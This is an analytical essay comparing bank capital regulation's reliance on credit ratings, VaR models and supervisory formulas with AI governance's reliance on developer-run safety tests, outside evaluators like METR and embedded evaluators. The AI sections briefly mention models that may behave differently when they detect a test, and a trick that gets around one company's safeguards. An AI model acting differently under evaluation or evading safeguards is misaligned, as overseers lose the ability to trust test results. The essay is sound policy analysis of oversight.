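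Banks disagreed, and *Setting the record straight on why leverage ratio must change*, an opinion article in American Banker, cites a test by The Clearing House, a banking industry group, as evidence that the leverage ratio was a flawed guide to failures in the crisis. The group's members wanted a lower requirement, but the ratio does miss differences in risk, since it treats a Treasury bond and a subprime loan alike. Washington Mutual counted as well capitalized on the day it closed, which required it to pass the leverage test.

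A measure that predicts well may also stop doing so once banks have to meet it, as happened with conduits. After the Enron scandal, new accounting rules would have put conduits' assets on the sponsoring banks' balance sheets, and the leverage ratio would have required American banks to hold capital against them. A bank could keep the assets off its balance sheet by selling somebody a note that absorbed the conduit's expected loss.

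The expected loss was tiny because defaults had been rare. One industry estimate put the notes at about 0.1% of a conduit's assets. For a $10 billion conduit, outside investors would take the first $10 million of losses and the bank would be exposed to most of the remaining $9.99 billion. Citigroup restructured two conduits with $93 billion of paper and kept less than $1 billion of their assets on its books.

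Counting those $92.7 billion in assets would have lowered Citigroup's core capital only slightly, from 4.8% of total assets to 4.6%. A strict leverage ratio would have required several billion dollars more capital, which would have helped but would not have covered losses as large as Citigroup's.

The shared measures hid something that a cruder measure could show, but all four bank agencies also had the cruder measure. At Citibank, the OCC read it correctly and lowered the bank's capital grade, but still let the exposures grow.

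### Unused powers, easy credit and housing policy

The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that regulators had ample power in many areas and chose not to use it. The SEC could have demanded more capital from the investment banks, and the New York Fed could have restrained Citigroup.

This is compatible with shared reliance, since a good capital ratio gave supervisors an excuse to wait. But it also covers failures that the measures did not contribute to. The Fed could have set lending standards for all mortgage companies at any time after 1994. No rating or model prevented it from seeing that lenders were making loans without checking borrowers' incomes.

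Three of the Commission's Republican members, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, dissented. They thought the majority paid too much attention to American regulation. House prices had also soared in Britain, Spain and Ireland, and banks got into trouble under several systems of supervision. The three dissenters began their explanation with a credit bubble, fed by large flows of money from abroad, that made borrowing cheap in many countries.

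That is a good argument against any explanation based on the SEC or OTS alone, but a weaker one against an explanation based on ratings and Basel standards, which crossed borders like the money. The three dissenters also listed credit rating failures among their ten essential causes. Another cause was a "common shock", in which unconnected firms failed because they had made similar bets on housing.

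Spain is the hardest case to explain by shared measures. Its regulators closed the conduit loophole with better capital rules for securitization, and its banks stayed out of the conduit business. Those rules could not protect banks from a property bust, and many Spanish savings banks collapsed a few years later because they had lent too much to property developers and home buyers.

Peter Wallison, the fourth Republican, wrote a separate dissent that blamed the crisis on American housing policy. He argued that the government had pushed Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and private lenders to lower their standards, and that by 2008 about half of all American mortgages, some 27 million, were subprime or otherwise risky. He thought there would have been no crisis without these loans.

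His total depends on a broad definition of a risky loan. The majority compared mortgages made to borrowers with similarly low credit scores. At the end of 2008, borrowers were seriously behind on payments for 6.2% of the loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had bought or guaranteed, compared with 28.3% of those in private securitizations. The worst loans were therefore mostly in the pools that the rating agencies had graded and Wall Street had sold. Housing policy also can't easily explain the booms in other countries.

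Politics may still have influenced the measures. Romano notes that influential members of the Basel Committee wanted a low risk weight for mortgages because they feared their banks would otherwise lend less to home buyers. There was also an economic case for it in the 1980s, when mortgage borrowers generally had good credit. American regulators could have raised the weight when subprime lending took off, but both major political parties supported wider home ownership.

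### From mortgage losses to a panic

The direct losses on mortgage securities were too small to account for the whole crisis. Cordell and colleagues estimated losses of $420 billion on CDOs. In April 2010 the International Monetary Fund expected banks worldwide to write off about $2.3 trillion for 2007 to 2010. Banks bore only part of the CDO losses, but even the full amount would be less than a fifth of that total. Many of the other write-offs were on ordinary loans that went bad in the recession.

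In Romano's summary, Gary Gorton, the finance professor who had designed AIG's model, argues that a bank run turned mortgage losses into a general panic. Banks and securities firms borrowed heavily through repos, in which the borrower sells a security and agrees to buy it back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. The lender keeps the security if the borrower can't pay. These loans worked like bank deposits, except that the government didn't insure them.

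A firm with $100 million of AAA mortgage bonds might borrow $98 million against them overnight. If the lender wants a 20% cushion the next morning, the firm can borrow only $80 million, and it has to find $18 million or sell bonds. When many firms have to sell, prices fall, and lenders ask for an even bigger cushion. Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns were exposed to this danger regardless of their risk weights.

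The run explains the timing and speed of the crisis much better than the capital rules do. The 2001 rule was more than five years old when the market broke down in August 2007, and it did not change that month. Economists disagree about how surprising the shock was. Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer think investors could have foreseen the fall in house prices well before the panic but neglected the risk.

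But Gorton's theory depends on ratings too. In his account, repo lenders relied on AAA ratings much as savers rely on deposit insurance, which let them lend without studying the borrower or the collateral. Once subprime defaults gave them a reason to doubt the ratings, they had no other way to tell good securities from bad. They also pulled back from securities backed by car loans and credit card debt, even though people were still repaying those debts.

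## What replaced ratings and bank models after the crisis?

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010, required every federal agency to find the rules in which it relied on credit ratings, delete the references, and choose another standard of creditworthiness. Banks and investors could still use ratings. The law also required each agency to make its new standards as uniform as feasible, so Congress was not objecting to the use of a common measure.

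The same law abolished OTS and divided its work among the OCC, the Fed and the FDIC.

### The search for a substitute

In August 2010 the four bank agencies asked the public for ideas in a Federal Register notice, *Alternatives to the Use of Credit Ratings in the Risk-Based Capital Guidelines* (2010). They wanted a measure that would separate risky assets from safe ones, lead different banks to the same assessment of similar assets, react quickly to bad news, leave little room for dodging the rules, encourage prudent risk management, and be simple to use. They admitted that no measure could do all of this well. A finer measure of risk, for example, would probably cost more to run.

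The agencies considered using credit spreads, companies' debt ratios and banks' own estimates of default. They also considered hiring an outside firm to assess securities, as insurance regulators had just done, but worried about "excessive reliance on a single third-party assessment of risk". Another option was a single formula written by regulators, and the agencies did not raise the same worry about it.

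*Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (Soroushian, 2016), a brief for the Treasury's Office of Financial Research, reports that regulators mostly replaced ratings with definitions in their rules on which bonds a bank may buy. A bond now counts as investment grade if the issuer has "adequate capacity to meet financial commitments". The bank must judge this itself and justify any use of a rating. This is close to what Comptroller O'Connor told bankers in 1936.

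Definitions are hard to use for setting capital requirements because words like "adequate" don't sort bonds into many grades. The Basel II standards had put corporate bonds into four risk categories. The American version of Basel III put them all into one, so a bank needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of bonds whether the company was very strong or rather shaky. Banks no longer benefited from inflated ratings on corporate bonds, but they also lost a reason to choose safer companies.

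For foreign government debt, the bank agencies turned to country risk classifications from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The OECD warns that these classifications do not measure the risk of lending to a government.

Other countries kept more of the old system. The Basel Committee proposed relying less on ratings, but by October 2015 it was preparing to allow them again, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Basel Likely to Allow for Use of Credit Ratings to Gauge Risk* (2015). The European Union also kept ratings in its bank capital rules, where they are one of several methods for securitizations. European and American banks can therefore own the same tranche but calculate the capital required for it differently, which gives the world's supervisors a little of the diversity that Romano recommended.

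### A formula for securitizations

For securitization tranches, the American agencies replaced ratings with the simplified supervisory formula approach. The calculation begins with the loans:

*K* = (1 − *W*) × *G* + 0.5 × *W*

*G* is the capital a bank would need to hold against the loans if it owned them directly, as a share of their value. *W* is the share of the loans that are at least 90 days late or in similar trouble. The formula in effect assumes that half of each troubled loan will be lost.

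The next step depends on where the tranche is in the stack. Any part of it that would absorb losses below *K* needs a dollar of capital for every dollar. Above *K*, the charge falls quickly. For a tranche that starts to lose money when the pool's losses reach *A* and is worthless when they reach *D*, with *A* at or above *K*:

capital per dollar = *p* × *K* × (e^(−(*A* − *K*)/(*p* × *K*)) − e^(−(*D* − *K*)/(*p* × *K*))) ÷ (*D* − *A*)

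Here e is about 2.718, and *p* is 0.5 for an ordinary securitization and 1.5 for one built from other securitizations, such as a CDO. The risk weight can't be lower than 20%, even if the formula gives a smaller number.

In the earlier example of the 2001 rule, the $100 million pool of home loans has a 50% risk weight, so *G* is 4%. If no borrower is seriously late, *K* is also 4%. The A-rated tranche covers losses from 4% to 8%, so the formula requires 0.02 × (1 − e⁻²) ÷ 0.04, or about 43 cents of capital per dollar. That is $1.73 million for the $4 million tranche, compared with $160,000 under the 2001 rule.

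| Tranche | 2001 rule | Formula, no loans seriously late | Formula, 10% seriously late |
|---|---|---|---|
| $92 million, AAA | $1.47 million | $1.47 million | $4.90 million |
| $4 million, A | $0.16 million | $1.73 million | $4.00 million |
| $2 million, BBB | $0.16 million | $2.00 million | $2.00 million |
| $1 million, BB | $0.16 million | $1.00 million | $1.00 million |
| $1 million, unrated | $1.00 million | $1.00 million | $1.00 million |
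| Total | $2.95 million | $7.20 million | $12.90 million |

The last column keeps a 50% weight on all the loans for simplicity, although the actual rule raises it for late ones.

The AAA tranche of a healthy pool needs the same amount of capital as before. The formula alone would give only $0.27 million, but the 20% minimum raises this to the old figure. The thin tranches below the AAA tranche need far more, which addresses the problem that the agencies described in 1997 but left in the 2001 rule.

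The biggest change is for CDOs. The invented CDO described earlier bought a $5 million BBB tranche from each of a hundred mortgage pools and issued $350 million of debt at AAA or better. Under the 2001 rule, banks needed $5.6 million of capital to hold that debt. If the mortgages have a 50% risk weight, banks now need about 55 cents of capital per dollar of each BBB tranche. The formula uses that figure to calculate the capital for the CDO's $350 million of debt, which comes to about $297 million. No bank would build up $50 billion of super-senior tranches for a tiny margin with that much capital required.

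So a better shared measure would have made a real difference. But regulators wrote this one after learning which securities had failed, and there is less reason to think it will measure the next product's risk accurately.

The formula also reacts late, because *W* counts only borrowers who have already stopped paying. Soroushian suggests that unemployment and house prices could give earlier warning. In 2006, lending standards for subprime pools were falling but few of the loans were seriously late, so the formula would have left the pools' AAA tranches at the minimum capital requirement. When borrowers did stop paying, every bank holding such a tranche would have needed more capital at the same time, much as after a downgrade.

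Replacing the rating agencies with a formula removes some of the old problems, because no issuer pays for the result and anyone can check the arithmetic. Smaller banks can use a cruder method, similar to the gross-up that bank regulators dropped in 2000. But most large holders of securitizations now depend on one formula, and dealers can design securities to do well under it, as they did with the rating agencies' software. Improving the formula reduces the risk of a common-cause failure, but adding more supervisors who rely on it doesn't.

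### New rules for trading books

The Basel Committee changed its rules for trading books in July 2009, and American banks had to follow the new rules from 2013. A bank now had to calculate VaR a second time, using data from a year of severe stress, and add the resulting charge to the ordinary one. Supervisors had considered a second VaR calculation in the 1990s but dropped the idea. For the $10 billion of mortgage bonds in the earlier example, the charge was $110 million using the calm year and $2.2 billion using the turbulent year, so the new rule would require about $2.3 billion in total.

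Stressed VaR still does little to measure the risk of securities too new to have been through a bad year. A bank that used AAA corporate bonds as a stand-in for its CDOs would again get a risk estimate that was much too low.

The Committee later decided to replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. Suppose one portfolio loses $10 million on each of its worst 25 days out of 1,000. Another loses $10 million on each of 24 of its worst 25 days and $510 million on the other. Both have a 97.5% VaR of $10 million, but the first has an expected shortfall of $10 million and the second $30 million.

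Expected shortfall reflects the size of extreme losses, which the 1996 backtest ignored. This measure would not have helped UBS, whose super-senior tranches showed almost no losses in the data. The Committee's separate decision to exclude securitizations from banks' trading models would have helped the bank more.

The United States has been slow to adopt these changes. Regulators proposed a version in 2023, met strong opposition, and started again. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) summarizes three new proposals that the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC published on March 19, 2026. The largest banks would stop using their own models to set capital for lending, a practice the agencies introduced in December 2007. They could still use models for market risk, but expected shortfall would replace VaR, and a standard method would serve as a fallback.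 The market risk rules would apply to other banks only if their trading activity exceeded 10% of total assets or $5 billion, up from $1 billion.

The proposals were nearly final in early December 2026. *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, had told Congress the Fed was preparing to finish the rules. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) reported that the Fed then scheduled a vote for December 10.

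The OCC (2026) expected the proposals to lower capital in the banking system modestly, while leaving it well above its level before the crisis. Plosser and Santos found that weaker banks had adjusted their credit models to make their loans look safer. Banks can't do this if they can't use their own models, but more banks will then depend on the same regulatory risk weights.

### The Fed's own stress tests

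Before the crisis, supervisors mostly reviewed stress tests that firms had designed themselves. Since 2009 the Fed has run its own. It sets out a hypothetical severe recession, uses its own models to estimate each large bank's losses, and bases part of the bank's capital requirement on the result. If a bank's capital ratio falls from 12% to 9% in the test, the bank needs roughly three percentage points of capital above the ordinary minimum.

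The Fed's stress tests address a gap at Bear Stearns, where nobody tested a fall in house prices together with a frozen market. The Fed can now require a scenario even if every bank considers it far-fetched. But all the banks face the same scenarios and models, so if the Fed leaves out the next disaster, the test will be wrong about all of them.

Banks complained instead that the Fed's secret models produced erratic and sometimes unfair results, and a lawsuit in 2024 led the Fed to propose changes (Hintze 2026). The Fed's board approved them by 6 votes to 1 on September 30, 2026. The Fed will ask for public comment on its models and scenarios every year and average each bank's results over two years (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It had already decided to keep the existing stress-based requirements until 2027.

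There are good arguments for and against publishing the models. Outsiders can find mistakes in a model only if they can see it, and Gerding complained that they could not see the industry's risk models before 2008. But a bank that knows the model can buy assets whose risk it underestimates, and other banks can buy the same ones. The Fed could reduce this danger by changing the scenarios substantially from year to year. Averaging results over two years makes capital planning easier but slows the response to changes in estimated losses. If a bank's estimated loss rises from 2% of its risk-weighted assets to 6%, the two-year average is only 4%.

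### The insurance experiment

Insurance regulators replaced ratings before Congress acted, but only for mortgage securities. Ratings still determined how much capital insurers had to hold against their other bonds. Economists could therefore compare the two groups, and that comparison is the best available test of what happens when supervisors change a shared measure.

The NAIC, the national association of insurance regulators, had a practical reason to act in 2009, because rating agencies had downgraded so many mortgage securities that the old rules would have required four times as much capital for them as in 2008. The NAIC said it doubted the ratings' accuracy. It hired the asset manager PIMCO to estimate losses on residential mortgage securities, and a year later it hired another, BlackRock, to do the same for commercial ones. Securities with a federal guarantee were exempt.

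Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, explain the new calculation. Leaving out some rounding into categories, it is:

capital = expected loss − the amount by which the insurer has already written the security down

Suppose a life insurer owns a B-rated mortgage security with a face value of $100 million, which it carries on its books at $90 million. Under the old rule, it needed capital equal to 10% of book value, or $9 million. Now suppose PIMCO expects a loss of $12 million on the security. The insurer has already recognized $10 million of that loss, leaving $2 million. Under the new rule, this puts the security in a category with a 1.3% charge, so the insurer needs about $1.2 million in capital.

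The new rule left almost no capital for unexpected losses, which are the losses capital is meant to cover. If the security in this example loses $30 million, the insurer has to cover another $20 million but has set aside only $1.2 million.

Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory reform and risk-taking*, calculated that insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital for mortgage securities in 2012, compared with $19.36 billion under the old system, a reduction of $15.63 billion. Hanley and Nikolova (2021), in *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations*, put the reduction from the same reform at $17.6 billion.

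Insurers changed their behavior in response. Becker and colleagues tracked the share of rated securities that were below investment grade.

| Year | Mortgage securities | Insurers' other bonds |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2008, average | 2.6% | about 5% |
| 2009 | 22% | about 5% |
| 2015 | 34% | about 5% |

The jump in 2009 came from the downgrades themselves. Afterwards, insurers became much less likely to sell downgraded mortgage securities, though they kept selling other downgraded bonds.

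The crisis could explain some of this, since a bad market is a poor time to sell. Becker and colleagues therefore compared securities just either side of the lines between capital categories. Two such securities can have almost the same expected loss but capital charges of 1.3% and 4.6%. Life insurers were between 1.2 and 6.3 percentage points more likely to sell a security on the side with the higher charge. Property and casualty insurers reacted at only one of the five lines. The capital charge clearly affected what life insurers sold, but the effect was moderate.

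The reform also led insurers to buy mortgage securities with lower ratings than before, and insurers whose portfolios had done worst in the crisis were more likely to buy low-rated ones, according to *Paper Spotlight*, Ellul's summary of the study by Hanley and Nikolova. Insurers were also less likely to raise new capital. The danger from new purchases was limited because few new mortgage securities came to market in those years.

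The regulators had a reasonable case for giving relief on securities that insurers already owned. If insurers had sold their downgraded securities all at once, prices would have fallen further. Many of the downgraded AAA securities also lost little in the end, so the old rule would have required a lot of capital against losses that never came. PIMCO's estimates may have been a better guide than the new ratings. However, the NAIC gave the same relief to new purchases, which this defense does not cover.

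The experiment has a weakness as a test of ratings because the NAIC changed both the source of the estimates and the amount of capital required for a given estimate at the same time. The second change probably explains much of the saving. Moody's ratings already measured expected loss, so PIMCO and BlackRock provided similar information. An equally generous rule based on ratings might have affected insurers in much the same way.

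The results show that a new measure can go wrong even without a conflict of interest at the firm that supplies it. PIMCO and BlackRock invested in mortgage securities themselves, but Becker and colleagues found no sign that the firms' estimates favored their own holdings. Capital could still be too low even if the estimates were honest, because regulators had chosen a formula that left out unexpected losses. The formula benefited large life insurers most, and these firms were probably the most able to influence the rules.

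By 2016 BlackRock was estimating losses on both kinds of mortgage security. State regulators chose the economic scenarios, but one company now supplied the figures for the whole industry, the drawback the bank agencies had mentioned in 2010.

### Who still relies on ratings?

The rating business remained concentrated as most federal rating rules ended. The larger agencies issued 98.8% of all ratings at the end of 2007 and 96.5% at the end of 2012, according to SEC figures in Carrier Management (2013). Ten firms had the SEC's approval by then, but the three largest still earned almost 95% of the revenue. Section 939A did not apply to state insurance rules or to investors' own guidelines, which often mention ratings.

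The main debate today is about insurers, which have bought a great deal of private credit, meaning loans that investors make directly to companies and don't trade on a public market. Much of this credit has a private rating, which the agency gives to the issuer and the investors but does not publish. Insurers can still use these ratings to work out how much capital they must hold.

In 2021 the NAIC replaced its six capital categories for bonds with a finer schedule to track risk more closely. Insurers whose existing bonds faced higher capital requirements under the schedule later bought more privately rated debt, as one would expect from McGuire's story about the junk bond. A private rating may be accurate, but outsiders have little chance of noticing one that is too high.

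The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, defends the insurers in *Private Credit and Insurance Regulation* (2026). It finds that insurers with more private debt are not financially weaker than others, and that a firm's estimated risk of insolvency does not rise when it buys more. It asks regulators to base any new capital rules on evidence. The request is fair, and a useful warning against treating all private credit as another subprime market. But a bank with many AAA-rated CDOs would probably have passed a similar test in 2006. If ratings are too generous, the harm may not appear until borrowers start to default.

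Regulators are already tightening some rules. Insurance Business' *Global capital revamp puts complex assets and FundedRe in regulators' sights* describes proposals for a more structured regime for private ratings and new capital charges for collateralized loan obligations, which are securitizations of loans to companies. Structured Credit Investor's *Risk-based capital modernisation a catalyst for insurance CLO allocations* describes a version in which insurers would need less capital for tranches rated from AAA to A. Thin BBB tranches would become less attractive to insurers, which bought an estimated 20% to 30% of those issued in the first half of 2025.

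The NAIC also has its own analysts, who grade unrated bonds. State regulators who doubt a bond's rating can ask these analysts to review it. Reviewing a random sample of privately rated bonds would be a better check, because a regulator who sees only a good rating may have no reason to doubt it.

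## Are AI overseers in the same position when they rely on developers' tests?

Governments that oversee the most capable AI models also get much of their evidence from the companies they oversee. Before releasing a model, a developer usually tests whether the model can, for example, break into a computer network, help someone make a biological weapon or deceive its users. These tests are more like banks' value-at-risk models than credit ratings, because the company builds the measure itself.

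### What public bodies get to see

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, sets out the details. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code also requires developers to bring in independent evaluators if they can find qualified ones. Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed the code by January 2026. Article 92 of the act lets the European Commission's AI Office test a model itself, or appoint experts to do so, if the developer's information is insufficient.

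Laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois require developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. In a Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of the nonprofit Fathom complains that this leaves developers "grading their own homework". Fathom campaigns for licensed private evaluators, but its description of the state laws is fair.

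Two government institutes run their own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has much less. Both have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) notes that CAISI cannot require companies to report incidents, and that since 2025 it has concentrated on cyber, biological and chemical risks.

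| Law or public body | Main evidence | Who runs the tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | model evaluations, attack tests, incident reports | developers, and outside evaluators under the code; the AI Office can also test |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | published safety frameworks and risk disclosures | developers |
| UK AI Security Institute | its own test results | the institute |
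| CAISI | its own test results | CAISI |

The institutes still need the companies' cooperation. As *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out, developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form.

### Who has compared AI oversight with finance?

Mehta thinks AI governance has a problem "structurally analogous" to the one bank regulation had before 2008. Finding a risk does not guarantee that anyone will act on it, and reviewing one model at a time can miss a danger building up at several companies. For example, a trick that gets around one company's safeguards may work on similar models at other companies before any company has finished its review.

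Mehta's solution borrows from the Basel standards. Regulators would score each model, and a higher score would require tighter controls, much as a riskier asset requires more capital. The main score is:

effective compute-at-risk = computing power used in training × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are numbers from 0 to 1. If two models differ only in reach, with one at 0.5 and the other at 0.05, the second gets a tenth of the first one's score. If regulators have underestimated the second model's reach, its controls will be much too loose. Mehta foresees part of this problem and sets a minimum reach for very capable models.

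Mehta defends such scores by arguing that risk-weighted assets are also estimates and have proved useful. That view is generous, because risk-weighted assets made super-senior tranches look nearly harmless. Mehta also wants authorities in several countries to use a common reporting format. If they also adopted the same scores, they would share any errors in them.

Others have made narrower comparisons. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) considers using benchmark tasks to regulate AI in financial firms, and notes that before 2008 the capital reported by institutions that later failed did not indicate problems. Brundage and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping" if evaluators compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate, as they think financial auditors did before the crisis. Online commentators have compared AI evaluators directly with the rating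 agencies.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a favorable precedent and suggested METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as one possible evaluator.

Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges adds that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

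Gyges is right about the difference in authority. The OCC could order Citibank to increase its reserves, but METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. The OCC also had about 50 examiners at Citibank, while METR has six people at Anthropic. But the OCC's legal power and staff did not stop Citibank from taking on its liquidity puts, and METR can publish its findings, which bank examiners normally cannot do.

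Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* suggests that financial auditing is perhaps the closest analogy, because it developed shared standards, licensing and clear liability over decades. That analogy suits the licensed evaluators Fathom wants, and it makes the problem look more solvable than a comparison with rating agencies does.

The point-by-point comparison below is the author's own, except where it names a source.

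### Who pays for the tests and controls them?

Developers pay for most safety tests and run them themselves, with good reason. They know their models best, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that outside evaluators put in only a fraction of the effort of the best internal teams. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, has noted that pressure to open up to outsiders may make companies examine themselves less rigorously, but also that companies may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would.

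Payment creates less of a conflict of interest for some outside evaluators than it did for the rating agencies. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. But an evaluator that wants to test the next model needs the developer's goodwill. Brundage and colleagues think this may pressure evaluators to avoid findings that could lead developers to withdraw access, so even an unpaid evaluator can have a conflict of interest.

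Developers also choose their evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that experts see this as a threat to independence. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several American proposals under which the state would license private verifiers and developers would typically select and pay them. This would resemble the way issuers chose and paid the rating agencies.

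To avoid this, *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favors letting a regulator choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a developer's risk loses its own money.

The insurance idea gives the evaluator a better incentive, but insurers with their own money at stake still got the risk badly wrong in the financial crisis. AIG did so when it insured super-senior CDO tranches, as did the bond insurers that sold protection to UBS. An insurer has a reason to look for good evidence about AI, but it may find only the tests that everyone else is using.

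### One result, several overseers

European regulators, American state officials and the public can use the same developer-run evaluation, so a mistake in it could mislead them all, as a wrong credit rating misled several bank supervisors.

Developers' tests have much weaker legal consequences than credit ratings did, though. An AAA rating automatically gave a tranche a 20% risk weight at every bank. No AI rating scale sets a legal requirement like this, so an official who distrusts a developer's test can ask for more evidence without changing a formula.

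Widely shared AI measures have already failed. Developers often quoted their models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, to show how well the models could write code. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark had lost its value. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, as the research group Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

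Memorized answers raise a model's score and faulty tests lower it, so the two errors can partly cancel. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 tasks on its own and has memorized the answers to another 15. It would score 75, but if faulty tests reject 10 of its correct solutions, it scores 65. That is close to the true 60, even though 25 of the tasks gave misleading results.

Comparing scores from several developers would not have exposed the problem, because the tasks were public and any of the developers' models could have been trained on them. Three high scores might look like three separate signs of progress when all three came partly from training on the same tasks.

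The failure of SWE-bench Verified did far less harm than the mortgage ratings did. The test measured programming skill, not safety, and its loss of value didn't force any company to raise money. A leading developer also exposed the faults itself. A shared safety test might be harder to abandon if laws depended on it.

### Is the second opinion really separate?

Some outside reviews start from the developer's own evidence. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work, Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft review by one of its teams and sample data from its earlier tests. METR (2026) reviewed a later sabotage report in much the same way.

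A flaw in the developer's test could go undetected in both the developer's report and METR's review, as the error in the CDO ratings went undetected in UBS's risk measures. The test, report and review may therefore not amount to three independent checks. A good reviewer might notice the flaw, but separate evidence would make that easier.

An outsider who reads the same evidence can still be useful. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case from August 2026, when Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In a confidential version of the report, Anthropic was less certain. It considered more than a doubling plausible, though it suspected that its best estimate, slightly under 2, was too high. METR calculated from one of the report's indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and thought "about 2"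 would have been more informative.

METR caught a misleading impression there, but it was working with Anthropic's figures. A government institute that tests a model itself can learn something new. Brundage and colleagues list the British and American institutes' pre-release tests as examples of outsiders getting deeper access to a model than usual.

A public body that runs its own tests can check a developer's judgment against evidence the developer did not produce, as bank supervisors could have done by examining the loans behind a CDO. The public learns less from these tests because governments rarely publish much about them. Brundage and colleagues single out the UK institute for sharing a relatively large, though still limited, amount.

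Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes update a model during an evaluation, which can invalidate the results, and that evaluators often have only days or weeks to test a model. They estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of leading models at the start of 2026.

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues studied how nine industries, including aviation and financial securities, divide such work between government and private auditors. Public bodies tended to do more of it when the possible harm was severe and uncertain and the information was sensitive. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to be directly involved in the most safety-critical AI tests, which might require hundreds of employees in the United States or the EU. Their findings describe common practice, but they did not measure which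 industries' arrangements worked best.

### Can passing a test protect a developer?

The SEC's staff used Bear Stearns's good capital ratio as an excuse to wait. Some proposals would give AI developers similar protection by law. California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from certain lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private organization. The bill failed, but Connecticut has passed a weaker version. Its pilot program lets the state approve up to five private verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

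The European code has a milder effect. Article 55 of the AI Act only allows developers to use the code to demonstrate compliance. Brundage and colleagues describe a stronger effect, writing that a developer that signs and complies with the code gains a presumption of conformity with the act.

Legal protection gives companies a reason to let outsiders examine them. But if passing a test provides complete protection, a developer gains little by looking for dangers the test misses, and a regulator who demands more may have to explain why the accepted test was not enough. Connecticut's approach is safer because a court can still consider other evidence.

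### What is a clean record worth?

Developers can run thousands of tests without finding a serious failure. If a model fails in a share *p* of cases and a tester runs *n* independent tests, then:

probability that every test is clean = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model with a real failure rate of *p* has at least a 5% chance of passing all *n* tests as long as *p* is no higher than about 3 ÷ *n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the real failure rate could still be 0.03%. At that rate, a model used 100 million times a day would fail 30,000 times a day.

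Most of those failures might be trivial, but a catastrophic one could be far too rare to appear in 10,000 tests. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but models may behave differently when they detect a test. Banks' VaR models likewise had clean records until the housing market declined.

AI testers have one great advantage over bank supervisors. They can put a model in an unusual and tempting situation thousands of times and watch what it does, whereas supervisors could not make American house prices fall in 2005 to see what would happen to a CDO. A deliberate search for failures is therefore much more informative than a long record of ordinary use. But it can only find the kinds of failure that somebody thought to look for, and as Brundage and colleagues note, the worst behavior it finds is only a lower bound on how badly the model might behave.

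### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why the evaluators wanted this access. Outsiders had often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. But a developer may use a model internally long before then, and the danger also depends on how well the developer monitors the model.

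Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for METR and set out what the company expects of evaluators, such as having expertise and holding no shares in the company. Anthropic gave the METR team company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company cannot veto METR's reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have narrower rights to publish.

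A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and public statements describe the terms of its agreement, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of Transluce's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
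|---|---|---|---|
| Team | six people | six people for four months | staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | similar to an employee's | limited to an agreed scope | a handful of models, their written reasoning and selected internal tests |
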